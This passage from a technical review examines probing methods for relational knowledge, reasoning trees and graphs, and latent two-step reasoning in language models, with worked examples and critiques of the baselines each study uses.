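Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They suspected that a map works when the subject alone already makes the answer prominent. To test this, they computed derivatives for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" at other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They subtracted each other subject's vector from the original subject's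 vector, multiplied the difference by the derivatives at that other subject, and averaged the results. The subtraction emphasizes what distinguishes the subject from others of its type. They then converted the average into a ranking of tokens and recorded where the model's answer to the actual question ranked. Although this procedure, which they call an entity lens, uses no information about the relation, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations.

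The correlation was lower in six other models, at 0.43 to 0.69. In three of them, converting the subject's hidden state into tokens predicted faithfulness better than the lens did, though in one the difference was negligible. When OLMo described subjects freely, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time, which fits this explanation. The map for capitals is one of the best, but OLMo mentioned a country's capital only 29% of the time.

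The number of possible answers also matters. The map from first names to gender was 29 points more faithful than the lens predicted, presumably because it had only two answers. The map from people to their fathers was 38 points less faithful than predicted. How often the objects occur in OLMo's training data was another fairly good predictor, with a correlation of 0.57.

Faithfulness can be misleading where answers share a first token. OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked which university they attended. A map that always gives "University" would match all 54 answers without any information about the person. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also warns about default tokens. A map should therefore be compared with a baseline that always gives the model's most common answer.

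Some failures probably occur because the model has not recognised the subject. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens ranked "machining" and "manufacturing" highly, since CNC is also a term for computer-controlled machine tools. These errors are therefore weak evidence about how the model encodes the relation.

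### What the maps extract

A faithful map for capitals may contain nothing specific to capitals. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps on the true objects instead of using derivatives and scored them against the truth instead of the model's answers, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.

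Many maps were interchangeable. Three maps, for the gender people associate with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree, each scored about 65% on the others' subjects. Maps whose objects are countries also worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

The overlap can also be superficial. A map trained to give the first letter of a word did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. The high faithfulness for superlatives in GPT-J may have a similar cause, since faithfulness is measured only on the first token.

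Rohweder and colleagues rewrote each map as the sum of a constant, which is the same for every subject, and a term that depends on the subject. They tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 right when they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities, but the constant alone got none. The constant therefore seems to select the relation, while the subject term seems to supply information about the country that both relations can use. The reverse swap worked less well, reducing the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

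### Reading the relation from attention heads

Popovič and Färber asked a different question: can a probe tell which relation a model is dealing with just before it produces the second name? Their probes use the contributions of single attention heads. Head h adds the following vector to the hidden state at position t:

Δₕ(t) = Oₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(t, j) vₕ(j)

Here vₕ(j) is the vector that the head computes from position j, Aₕ(t, j) is the attention weight from t to j, and the matrix Oₕ converts the weighted sum into an update to the hidden state. A layer's attention output is the sum of these updates over all its heads.

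The sentences came from a part of the FewRel dataset that covers 16 relations. Because a decoder might reach the second name before the words that express the relation, Popovič and Färber first showed the model the whole sentence with both names blanked out, then had it process the same sentence with the names filled in. They recorded the heads' contributions just before the second name.

In each round, a linear probe learned to distinguish five relations from five examples each. To keep the input manageable, they selected up to 3,000 coordinates per relation that best separated the training examples. Guessing would score 20%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

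| What the probe receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contributions of separate heads | 91.1% |
| Full state at the attention step | 86.8% |
| Separate heads, contribution from the first name's last token only | 64.6% |
| The same contribution, summed over heads | 59.9% |

Separate heads also worked best in the three other models, scoring 89.7 to 91.1%. The low scores for the first name's last token fit the account of recall in which information about the relation comes mainly from other words. But those words are in the prompt, and Popovič and Färber note that existing classifiers exceed 97% on a harder version of the task. The probes therefore show where the relation is easy to read inside the model, but they don't show that the model knows anything beyond the text.

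With all 16 relations and names in either order, average F1 scores fell to between 67 and 72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Precision (how often the probe was right when it predicted a given relation) tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects in Wikidata and for relations whose subject and object are often linked in other ways. It was higher when the example sentences used similar words and when the probe drew on fewer heads. These are only correlations, and a relation like "part of" may simply be harder to recognise in a sentence.

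The link with similar wording could mean that the probes rely on shortcuts, such as predicting "crosses" whenever the word "bridge" appears. Because the probes are linear, Popovič and Färber could divide each score among the words of the prompt. They compared each word's share with how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The average correlation was only about 0.1, and 5.3 to 7.7% of the probes' errors clearly followed words characteristic of the predicted relation.

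This evidence against shortcuts is weaker than it looks because shortcuts that lead to correct answers do not appear among the errors. Close to half of the positive evidence for the probes' predictions also came from characteristic words, and with five examples per relation, the researchers could identify only a few of these words. A text-only baseline would test for shortcuts more directly.

### Matching the model's probabilities

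Faithfulness only considers the model's top answer. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, introduced a probe that tries to match the probabilities of all permitted answers. They ran a sentence through the model together with a question, such as what tense it is in, and recorded the probabilities p of "past", "present" and "future". They then ran the sentence without the question and trained a linear probe on its hidden state h to predict the same probabilities:

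q(y) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ_z exp(w_z · h + b_z)

Each possible answer y has its own weights w_y and constant b_y. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

D is 0 if the model's and the probe's probabilities are identical. If the model gives the three tenses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the probe gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, both choose "past", but D is 0.09. The probe therefore has to reproduce the model's confidence as well as its choice. The probe needs no correct labels and is faster than computing derivatives.

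Valer and colleagues tested four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity and truth. These are not links between a subject and an object like those in LAMA, so the results are only indirect evidence about facts. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe matched the model's choices with F1 scores of 0.98 for language, 0.88 for subjectivity, and above 0.90 for tense and truth. For Gemma 2 2B, the probe did well on tense and truth but reached only 0.62 for language, and its score for subjectivity was no better than that of a control probe trained on shuffled hidden states.

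A version of the derivative-based map came close to these results only for truth. Valer and colleagues conclude that the map misses linear structure that their probe finds. However, the two methods used different prompts, which changed the models' answers.

A probe can predict a model's choices even when those choices are wrong. Llama was no better at recognising subjective sentences than always guessing the more common label, but the probe still predicted most of its answers. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence on this task, so there was little variation for a probe to predict.

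The effect of phrasing depended on the model. When the researchers asked in Italian or Spanish, rather than English or Chinese, what language a sentence was in, the probe's match with Gemma's answers fell by an average of 12.5 points. With Llama, only Italian made a difference (6.7 points). They also asked whether sentences were true, using the answers "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No". Llama's results hardly changed, while Gemma's varied considerably, especially in early layers. The probe's input doesn't include the question, so the sentence's hidden state stays the same and only the answers the probe has to predict change. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that the hidden state has lost information about the sentence's language or truth.

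### Three separate findings

The claim that a model "encodes a relation" can mean that a probe can identify the type of relation, that a probe can recover the object from the subject, or that the model can output the fact. None of these guarantees the others.

The head-level probes identify only the type of relation. Such a probe could correctly classify a sentence about where an unknown person was born as "place of birth" even if the model had no information about which town it was.

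The model could name company CEOs, although no linear map could recover them from the subject. Conversely, a linear map can recover facts that the model misstates. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that, for example, stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, all about facts GPT-J otherwise got right, it ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. Information about the true object was therefore still present in many cases where the model answered falsely. Hernandez and colleagues also used inverted maps to change the model's answers, which tests whether the model uses this information.

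A model may also state a fact once without knowing it reliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it, using only the model's behaviour. A fact counts as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one context, for example when given the original text up to the object. It counts as known only if the model answers correctly however the question is phrased, both from subject to object and from object to subject. LAMA cannot establish knowledge in this stricter sense because it uses one template per relation and blanks out only the object.

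## Trees and graphs of reasoning steps

An argument combines several facts with rules, and each conclusion depends on earlier ones, so the steps form a tree or a more general graph. Researchers looked for such structures in hidden states by adapting a method from the study of grammar, where the trees are the parse trees of sentences.

### Turning distances into a tree

The parse trees here are dependency trees like those for discourse, with words in place of discourse units. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post on the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is only one link away from "was", since the chef has run out of food. These distances are enough to draw the tree, because every pair of words at distance 1 is joined by a link.

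Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between hidden states match distances in the parse tree. Hidden states encode many other things too, so the probe first learns a matrix B that projects out whatever is irrelevant to the tree. With d(i, j) for the number of links between words i and j, and n for the number of words in a sentence, training looks for the B that minimises

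Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

In the dependency tree of "The dog chased cats", *dog* and *cats* are children of *chased*, and *the* is a child of *dog*. A model might give these words four-coordinate hidden states: *the* (1, 0, 1, 0), *dog* (1, 0, 0, 2), *chased* (0, 0, 0, 0) and *cats* (0, 1, 0, 2).

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance, all coordinates | Squared distance, first three |
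|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| dog, chased | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| the, chased | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the, cats | 3 | 7 | 3 |

With all four coordinates, the closest pairs are "the" with "chased" and "dog" with "cats", but the tree links neither pair. The distances for four pairs are each off by 4. The sum counts every pair in both orders, so the loss is 32/16 = 2. The fourth coordinate only marks nouns, and a matrix B that drops it reduces the loss to 0.

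Squaring the distances matters because it lets each link have its own direction at right angles to the others, so the squared lengths of the links add up by Pythagoras' theorem. If plain distances had to match the number of links, "dog" and "cats" would have to lie on opposite sides of "chased", and there would be nowhere to put a third word one link from "chased" and two links from both "dog" and "cats".

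A second probe learns a projection under which the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. In the example, the same B also works for depth and gives 0 for "chased", 1 for "dog" and "cats", and 2 for "the". Depth shows which of two linked words is closer to the root.

To draw a tree from the predicted distances, Hewitt and Manning linked the closest words first and skipped any link that would close a loop. They then counted how many links matched the human annotation, ignoring direction:

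| Source of the vectors | Links right | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo, lookup layer | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Untrained network on ELMo's lookup layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The probe reached its full accuracy with only 64 to 128 of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The trained models score 17 to 23 points higher than the untrained network on links, so the probe isn't simply learning to parse. But the chain shows how much of a parse word order alone can recover, and later work found that the probe is biased towards word order. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as linked words get further apart, and that a distracting noun next to the main verb is enough to cause a wrong parse.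 One suspected cause is that most links in the training data join adjacent words. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also found that long distances lower the probe's performance, though not for every grammatical relation. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, this literature also never properly separated syntax from meaning. Both problems carry over to reasoning, where a step often directly follows the step it depends on and the wording of a statement may reveal its role.

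### Reasoning trees in attention

An early attempt to find reasoning trees used attention weights instead of hidden states. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), Hou, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to name the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, training a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. In the tree for this task, the k smallest numbers are the leaves and the k-th smallest is the root. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA two language tasks. In ProofWriter, the model gets a list of facts and rules and must say whether a further statement is true. ARC has multiple-choice questions from school science exams.

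Their method, MechanisticProbe, takes the attention that the last token pays to each number or statement in each layer, averaged over heads. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the most similar training items, first decides which statements the solution needs. It then decides the height of each needed statement in the tree. Hou and colleagues compared both results with those from a randomly initialised model:

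score = (F − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

F is the F1 score, averaged over the labels. For the second-smallest number, the classifier predicted the heights with an F1 of 0.995 on the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.732 on the random one, which gives (0.995 − 0.732)/(1 − 0.732) = 0.98.

Across the values of k, the fine-tuned models scored 0.77 to 0.94 for finding the needed numbers and 0.88 to 0.98 for their heights. GPT-2 without fine-tuning, which never solved the task, scored at most 0.26 and 0.21. The fine-tuned models attended to the k smallest numbers from the first layers on but didn't single out the k-th smallest until about layer 10 of 12.

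This fits a two-stage procedure, but the tree has only one level, and its root is the answer. To get the heights right, the classifier only has to identify which of the k numbers the model is about to output. A model that copies its answer from the input will probably attend strongly to that number, whatever procedure it used to find it.

The ProofWriter trees are just as shallow, because Hou and colleagues discarded all those with more than one level. They had good reason to, since a conclusion that takes several steps can be reached by more than one route. Suppose the text says that Erin is cold, that cold people are rough and that rough people are white. A reader can conclude that Erin is rough and then that she is white, or can first combine the rules into "cold people are white". The annotated tree contains only the first route, and nobody knows which one the model takes.

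With one level left, the height mostly separates a fact such as "Erin is cold" from a rule such as "If someone is cold then they are rough". These differ in wording and length, so a probe could score highly on height even if the model did little reasoning. When the text had only two statements, even the randomly initialised LLaMA gave perfect heights. The formula then divides zero by zero, but the paper reports a score of 100%.

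Finding the needed statements is the more demanding test, and here the results were weaker:

| Task, with four solved examples in the prompt | LLaMA's accuracy | Needed statements | Heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ProofWriter, 12 statements | 90.5% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ARC, one-level trees | 56.3% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

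With 24 statements, LLaMA still answered most questions correctly, but its attention hardly showed which statements it needed. On ARC, its attention showed this almost perfectly, but LLaMA got little more than half the questions right. Both patterns would be surprising if the score measured how well the model reasons.

Within ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues did find that LLaMA's accuracy correlated with the score for heights (0.71) and, more weakly, with the score for needed statements (0.27), across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 questions. Accuracy and the height score may both have been higher in samples that happened to contain more easy questions.

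They also removed attention heads from GPT-2. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular rank, and hardly changed when they removed the 40% most focused on particular positions. They conclude that GPT-2 reasons along the tree. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so the experiment isn't evidence for their tree over other procedures.

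### Walking through small trees

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) returned to hidden states and used a task in which the tree is explicit. Each prompt contains a binary tree drawn in text characters, with three or seven randomly numbered nodes. The model must give the shortest path from one node to another, or to a second node and then a third. It may reason at length first, but its last line must list the nodes on the path.

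The main models tested were three that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write out their reasoning, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave exactly the right path in 23%, 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. Three ordinary chat models did so in 3 to 18% of cases.

Dawes and colleagues reduced the hidden state of each node's number in the final answer to ten coordinates using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. A distance probe projected these coordinates to at most five dimensions, where the unsquared distance between two nodes had to match the number of links between them. A depth probe predicted each node's depth from a weighted sum.

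In the 14B reasoning model, both probes did best in layers 25 to 35 and beat a baseline with shuffled nodes. The distance probe's mean squared error fell with model size, from about 1.2 for the smallest reasoning model to 0.6 and 0.4 for the larger ones. The depth probe did less well. Its correlation with true depth over all test examples was only 0.37 to 0.42 in the three models, even in the best layer. When Dawes and colleagues retrained the probes on five separate parts of the training data, they found similar directions each time. Both probes did clearly better on paths that the model got right.

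Dawes and colleagues then tested the probes on trees with three or four levels below the root instead of one or two. The probes still predicted distance well but predicted depth poorly, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 across layers. They suggest that a model can represent the distance between two nodes locally, but needs a stable reference to the root to represent depth.

### Distance or place in the list?

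There is a simpler explanation for the distance results. In an invented tree, node 4 is the root, its children are 1 and 6, node 5 hangs from 1, and node 2 hangs from 6. The shortest path from 5 to 2 is:

| Place in the answer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Links from node 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The number of links between two nodes on a shortest path equals the difference between their positions in the list. A hidden state that recorded only how far the model had got in its answer would therefore be enough to predict every distance correctly. Shuffling the nodes also destroys this match, so comparison with the shuffled baseline can't show whether the hidden states encode distance in the graph or only position in the answer.

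Position would also explain the other findings. The distance between two nodes equals the difference in their positions in both deep and shallow trees, so the distance probe should transfer well. Depth falls and then rises along the path, so position alone doesn't determine it, and the depth probe should do worse. When the model's path is wrong, it may jump between nodes that aren't neighbours, so distance no longer matches the difference in position. A probe that relied on position would then make more errors, as the distance probe did.

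Half of the examples visit three nodes, and some of these can separate the two explanations because the path doubles back. For the path from 5 to 4 and back to 5, the answer is 5, 1, 4, 1, 5. The two mentions of node 1 are two places apart in the list but have a tree distance of 0. Dawes and colleagues show plots of such paths in which repeated nodes lie close together, as their tree distance implies. But they picked these plots for their quality, and two mentions of the same number would probably have similar hidden states anyway. A much better test would be to give a probe only each node's place in the list and score it separately on paths that double back.

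The choice of tokens also limits what the probes can show about reasoning. By the time the model writes its last line, it has processed the drawing and may have worked out the path in its written reasoning, so the hidden states could encode a path that the model is copying from its own text. Probing the model before it starts to write, or as it chooses each move, would test the reasoning more directly.

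### Removing the probes' directions

To test whether the models use these directions, Dawes and colleagues projected them out of the hidden states in one layer while the model solved problems it had got right before. They removed six dimensions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe. They compared this with removing the six main directions of variation in the hidden states of the written reasoning. In layer 31 of the 14B reasoning model, removing the probe dimensions lowered accuracy about as much as this baseline and changed the scores of the answer tokens more. It changed those scores less than removing the six main directions of variation among the node tokens did.

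These two comparisons are more informative than the third, which removes a random set of six dimensions. Six random directions contain only a tiny part of a hidden state with thousands of coordinates, whereas the probes' directions all lie, by construction, within the ten along which the node tokens vary most. Removing the probes' directions is therefore bound to do more damage, even if they have nothing to do with trees. Six random directions drawn from within those ten would be a fairer control.

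Dawes and colleagues extended the work to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model's solutions to these problems have no numbered nodes, so the researchers asked another language model which earlier steps each step depended on. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each step.

| GSM8K, correctly solved problems | 14B reasoning model | 14B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, distance probe | 0.29 | 0.26 |
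| Correlation, depth probe | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy lost, distance directions removed | 5.5 points | 33.8 points |
| Accuracy lost, random directions removed | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |

The correlations for distance are weak. Those for depth are stronger, but depth in a worked solution largely follows the order of the steps, since later steps build on earlier ones. The chat model wrote shorter solutions, in which more steps depended on the one just before, and its depth probe did slightly better, as one would expect if the probe relied on order.

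For the reasoning model, the two ablations differ by about ten problems out of 364. The chat model's loss is far larger than its loss from ablating random directions, but Dawes and colleagues think this is because the model is more fragile, not because it represents the hierarchy better.

On HiBench, a benchmark of tasks with hierarchical structure, the probes showed the reverse of the pattern in the deeper trees: depth had a correlation of 0.91 and distance one of 0.37. The ablation results were mixed. The reported percentages for 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes correspond to these counts:

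| | No ablation | Probes' directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still right, of 33 right before | 33 | 17 | 24 |
| Now right, of 49 wrong before | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| Total right, of 82 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Removing the probes' directions made nearly half of the right answers wrong, but it also made just as many wrong answers right. If the model needed these directions to find common ancestors, it should have given fewer right answers overall. The directions evidently affect the output, but this is a weaker claim than that the model needs them for the task. Dawes and colleagues call the evidence outside the small trees exploratory.

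### From trees to graphs

In a tree, each step supports only one later step. Real arguments often use a conclusion twice, which requires a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which links have a direction and never lead back to their starting point. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, first published in January 2026 and since revised, trained probes to recover such graphs. (Zhong is not the Zhong of OptiPrompt.)

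Their example from ProofWriter asks whether Fiona is nice. The text says that she is cold, and the rest follows from rules:

| Statement | Follows from | Longest path to the conclusion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | given | 5 | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 4 | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 3 | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 2 | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 1 | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 0 | 5 |

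A statement's depth is its distance from the conclusion, measured along the longest path. "Fiona is green" directly supports the conclusion "Fiona is nice", but it also leads there through "Fiona is young", "Fiona is smart" and "Fiona is red", so its depth is 4. Two statements can therefore be adjacent (joined by a direct link) and still be far apart. If no directed path joins two statements, their distance is undefined.

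For each statement, Zhong and colleagues gave a frozen model the full list of facts and rules followed by that statement alone, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. Call this average z. The depth probe is a single weighted sum, w·z. It trains on pairs of statements one level apart and has to score the deeper one higher. With s for the deeper statement's score minus the other's, the loss is

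log(1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the deeper statement scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. A second probe uses the absolute differences between two statements' coordinates to predict the distance between them. A third predicts whether two statements are adjacent.

In Qwen3-14B, all three improved quickly over the early layers, peaked at around layer 25 of 40, and then declined slightly. For one proof with six links, the reconstruction at layer 8 recovered up to four of the links but added many false ones. At layer 22 it had five of the six and few false ones, and by layer 28 it had lost the longest link again. Probes on earlier layers were best at placing the early steps of a proof, and probes on later layers were best at placing the later steps. Scores rose with model size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Extra training for following instructions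 or for reasoning made much less difference.

### What the baselines rule out

This set-up avoids some of the problems with the final-answer tokens in *H-Probes*. Each statement comes last in its own input, so its place in a written solution can't reveal its depth. Wording alone doesn't explain the results either. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model only the statement, without the facts and rules, the scores stayed low in every layer. A classifier on word counts did little better than chance, and shuffling the labels brought the correlations close to zero.

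The wording still gives the probe one cue, because the given facts appear word for word in the text and derived conclusions usually don't. A probe could place "Fiona is cold" near the start of the proof because the same sentence appeared earlier in the input, and transformers detect such repetition easily. None of the three baselines tests for this, since the cue depends on comparing the statement with the text. A simple check for repeated sentences would test for it, as would scoring the probe only on derived conclusions.

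The model's input in this experiment also leaves out the question, so the model has no information that the proof should end with "Fiona is nice". If the depth probe detects more than repetition, it probably detects the number of steps between a statement and the given facts. That would be interesting, since the model would have had to work through several rules to represent it. But the result would be about how the model processes a statement it is given, whereas a model answering a question has to find the intermediate conclusions itself.

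Evidence for a graph, as opposed to a chain of steps, depends on the adjacency probe, and here depth gives most of the answer away:

| Levels apart | Pairs in the test set | Share joined by a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 11% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 9% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 8% |

Someone who knew only the depths could link every two statements one level apart. By these counts, 90% of those links would be correct, and the correct ones would make up 82% of all the links in the table, for an F1 of 0.86. Only the other 18%, such as the link from "green" to "nice", require knowing more than the depths. Zhong and colleagues analysed links by how many levels they span, but they rescaled the results within each group from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. The rescaled results show where a signal peaks but not how strong it is.

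They repeated the study on two other tasks. For GSM8K, GPT-5 mini turned each worked solution into a graph of short statements, and they kept only problems with at least five levels. The layer pattern was the same, and the scores were generally higher. The two wording-based baselines also did slightly better than on ProofWriter, probably because the wording of everyday statements hints more at where they belong in the solution. For example, "Ernesto is 11 years old now" sounds like a given fact, while "Jayden is 4 years old now" sounds like a final answer.

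For TACO, a dataset of programming problems, a converter built the graphs from reference solutions in Python. It linked each line to the earlier lines whose variables it uses and to the loops or conditions around it. This avoids relying on a language model to judge the dependencies, but only 60 problems were left for testing. A line of code can only use what earlier lines have computed, so later lines again tend to be deeper in the graph.

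### Correct answers and steering

Zhong and colleagues also had the models answer the ProofWriter questions and compared the outcomes with the probe scores. The probes ordered the statements better and identified the final conclusion more often on problems that the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong or didn't finish. However, the groups overlapped heavily, so a good score was only weak evidence that the model had answered a given problem correctly. Shorter proofs may also be easier for the model to solve and for the probe to order, which could explain the difference. Comparing only proofs of the same size would control for this.

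In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues stopped three variants of Qwen3-4B at points between 0 and 8,192 tokens into their output, appended each statement of the known graph to the text so far, and probed it as before. The better the probes could reconstruct the graph, the more problems the variant tended to solve in the end. This relationship was strongest on ProofWriter and weaker on GSM8K and TACO. It may partly reflect what the model had already written. If a half-finished solution contains "Fiona is green" and then "Fiona is young", the appended statements repeat sentences from the text, and the order of those sentences reveals their depth in the graph. A variant that writes correct steps sooner would then get better probe scores and more right answers, even if its hidden states added no information beyond the text.

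Steering can test for more than correlation. Zhong and colleagues paused Qwen3-4B partway through its solution and found the latest mention of each statement from the known graph. They then calculated a small change to the hidden states of those words, at layer 21, that would bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. They applied this change, recomputed everything that depended on it and let the model continue. Of 363 problems, the model solved 47 without steering and 63, 71 or 73 with it, depending on the settings.

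The probes' directions therefore seem to affect the answers, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the calculation uses the correct graph, which shows which statements belong to the proof and which one concludes it. The change may have helped by giving the model part of the solution, and the method can't help with a problem whose graph nobody knows. Second, the comparison doesn't include a random change of the same size. On HiBench, removing random directions made 11 of 49 wrong answers right and 9 of 33 right answers wrong, so a random change can alter many answers without adding any information. Steering towards a wrong graph would address both concerns. If the model then solved fewer problems than with a random change, and its written steps followed the wrong graph, that would be much better evidence that it uses the structure the probes find.

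## Intermediate answers in two-step questions

Two-step questions leave the model to find the intermediate answer. For example, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model should complete with "Yoko Ono".

| Part of the question | In the example |
|---|---|
| Starting entity | Imagine |
| First step | find the performer of Imagine |
| Bridge entity | John Lennon |
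| Second step | find the spouse of John Lennon |
| Answer | Yoko Ono |

If the model answers immediately, Lennon's name appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so any representation of him must be in the activations.

Answering a two-step question without writing out the intermediate answer is much harder for models than answering the two steps separately, but the best models have improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a blog post from January 2026, tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without writing out reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained smaller models from scratch and found that the ability barely emerges at 8 billion parameters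 and a trillion training tokens.

### Reading a hidden state without a trained probe

A classifier can only choose among the labels in its training data, which is a limitation when the bridge entity could be any of thousands of people. Most studies of two-step questions therefore use parts of the model itself to read its hidden states.

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's output step too early. It puts the hidden state hₗ of a middle layer through the output matrix U, which the model normally uses only after the last layer:

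pₗ = softmax(U · N(hₗ))

N is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. If "John" becomes more probable at the token "Imagine", the model may be recalling Lennon. This test works only if the middle layer represents Lennon in roughly the format that the output matrix can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM, and that layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens is meant to correct for these differences with a trained linear map for each layer.

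Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, instead have a model describe the hidden state in words. In the version most common in this literature, the researcher:

1. runs the two-step question and saves the hidden state of one token at one layer
2. writes a second prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with a placeholder, "x"
3. runs the second prompt and replaces the hidden state of "x" with the saved one
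4. lets the model continue, and checks whether it names John Lennon.

The logit lens in effect places the saved state directly in the last layer. Patchscopes can also read earlier layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. Its descriptions of the last token of "Alexander the Great" changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander as the model processed the token. On twelve tasks that involved extracting facts and common-sense attributes, Patchscopes clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

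The logit lens and Patchscopes don't learn from labelled examples, so they can't memorise labels as a trained probe can. But in Patchscopes, the layers after the transplant can add information. If the hidden state represents only the song "Imagine", the model might still describe it as a song by John Lennon, because those layers can retrieve his name while the model generates the description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful description doesn't guarantee that the hidden state contained all the information.

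### Evidence for the two steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. To test the first step, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. In the Lennon example, this means checking whether "John" is more probable after "the performer of Imagine" than after the same phrase with another artist's song. Since the word "Imagine" alone may make "John" more probable, they also ran a comparison that kept the song and changed the relation.

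To test the second step, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that makes "John" more probable. If the model uses Lennon to find the answer, its output should become more like its output for "The spouse of John Lennon is".

| Test, best layer | Chance | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, changing the song | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| First step, changing the relation | 50% | 63% | 76% |
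| Second step | 50% | 64% | 61% |

Evidence for the first step grew with model size, but evidence for the second did not. Both tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in probability counts as much as a large one.

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded together for 46% of prompts when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed. Two unrelated tests with the success rates in the table would both succeed in about 45% and 40% of cases, so the combined figures add little to the separate ones. Yang and colleagues instead compare them with 25%, the rate expected if each test had a 50% chance of success. The evidence was much better for some types of question, such as those about the anthem of the country that a given president leads.

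### A first step that comes too late

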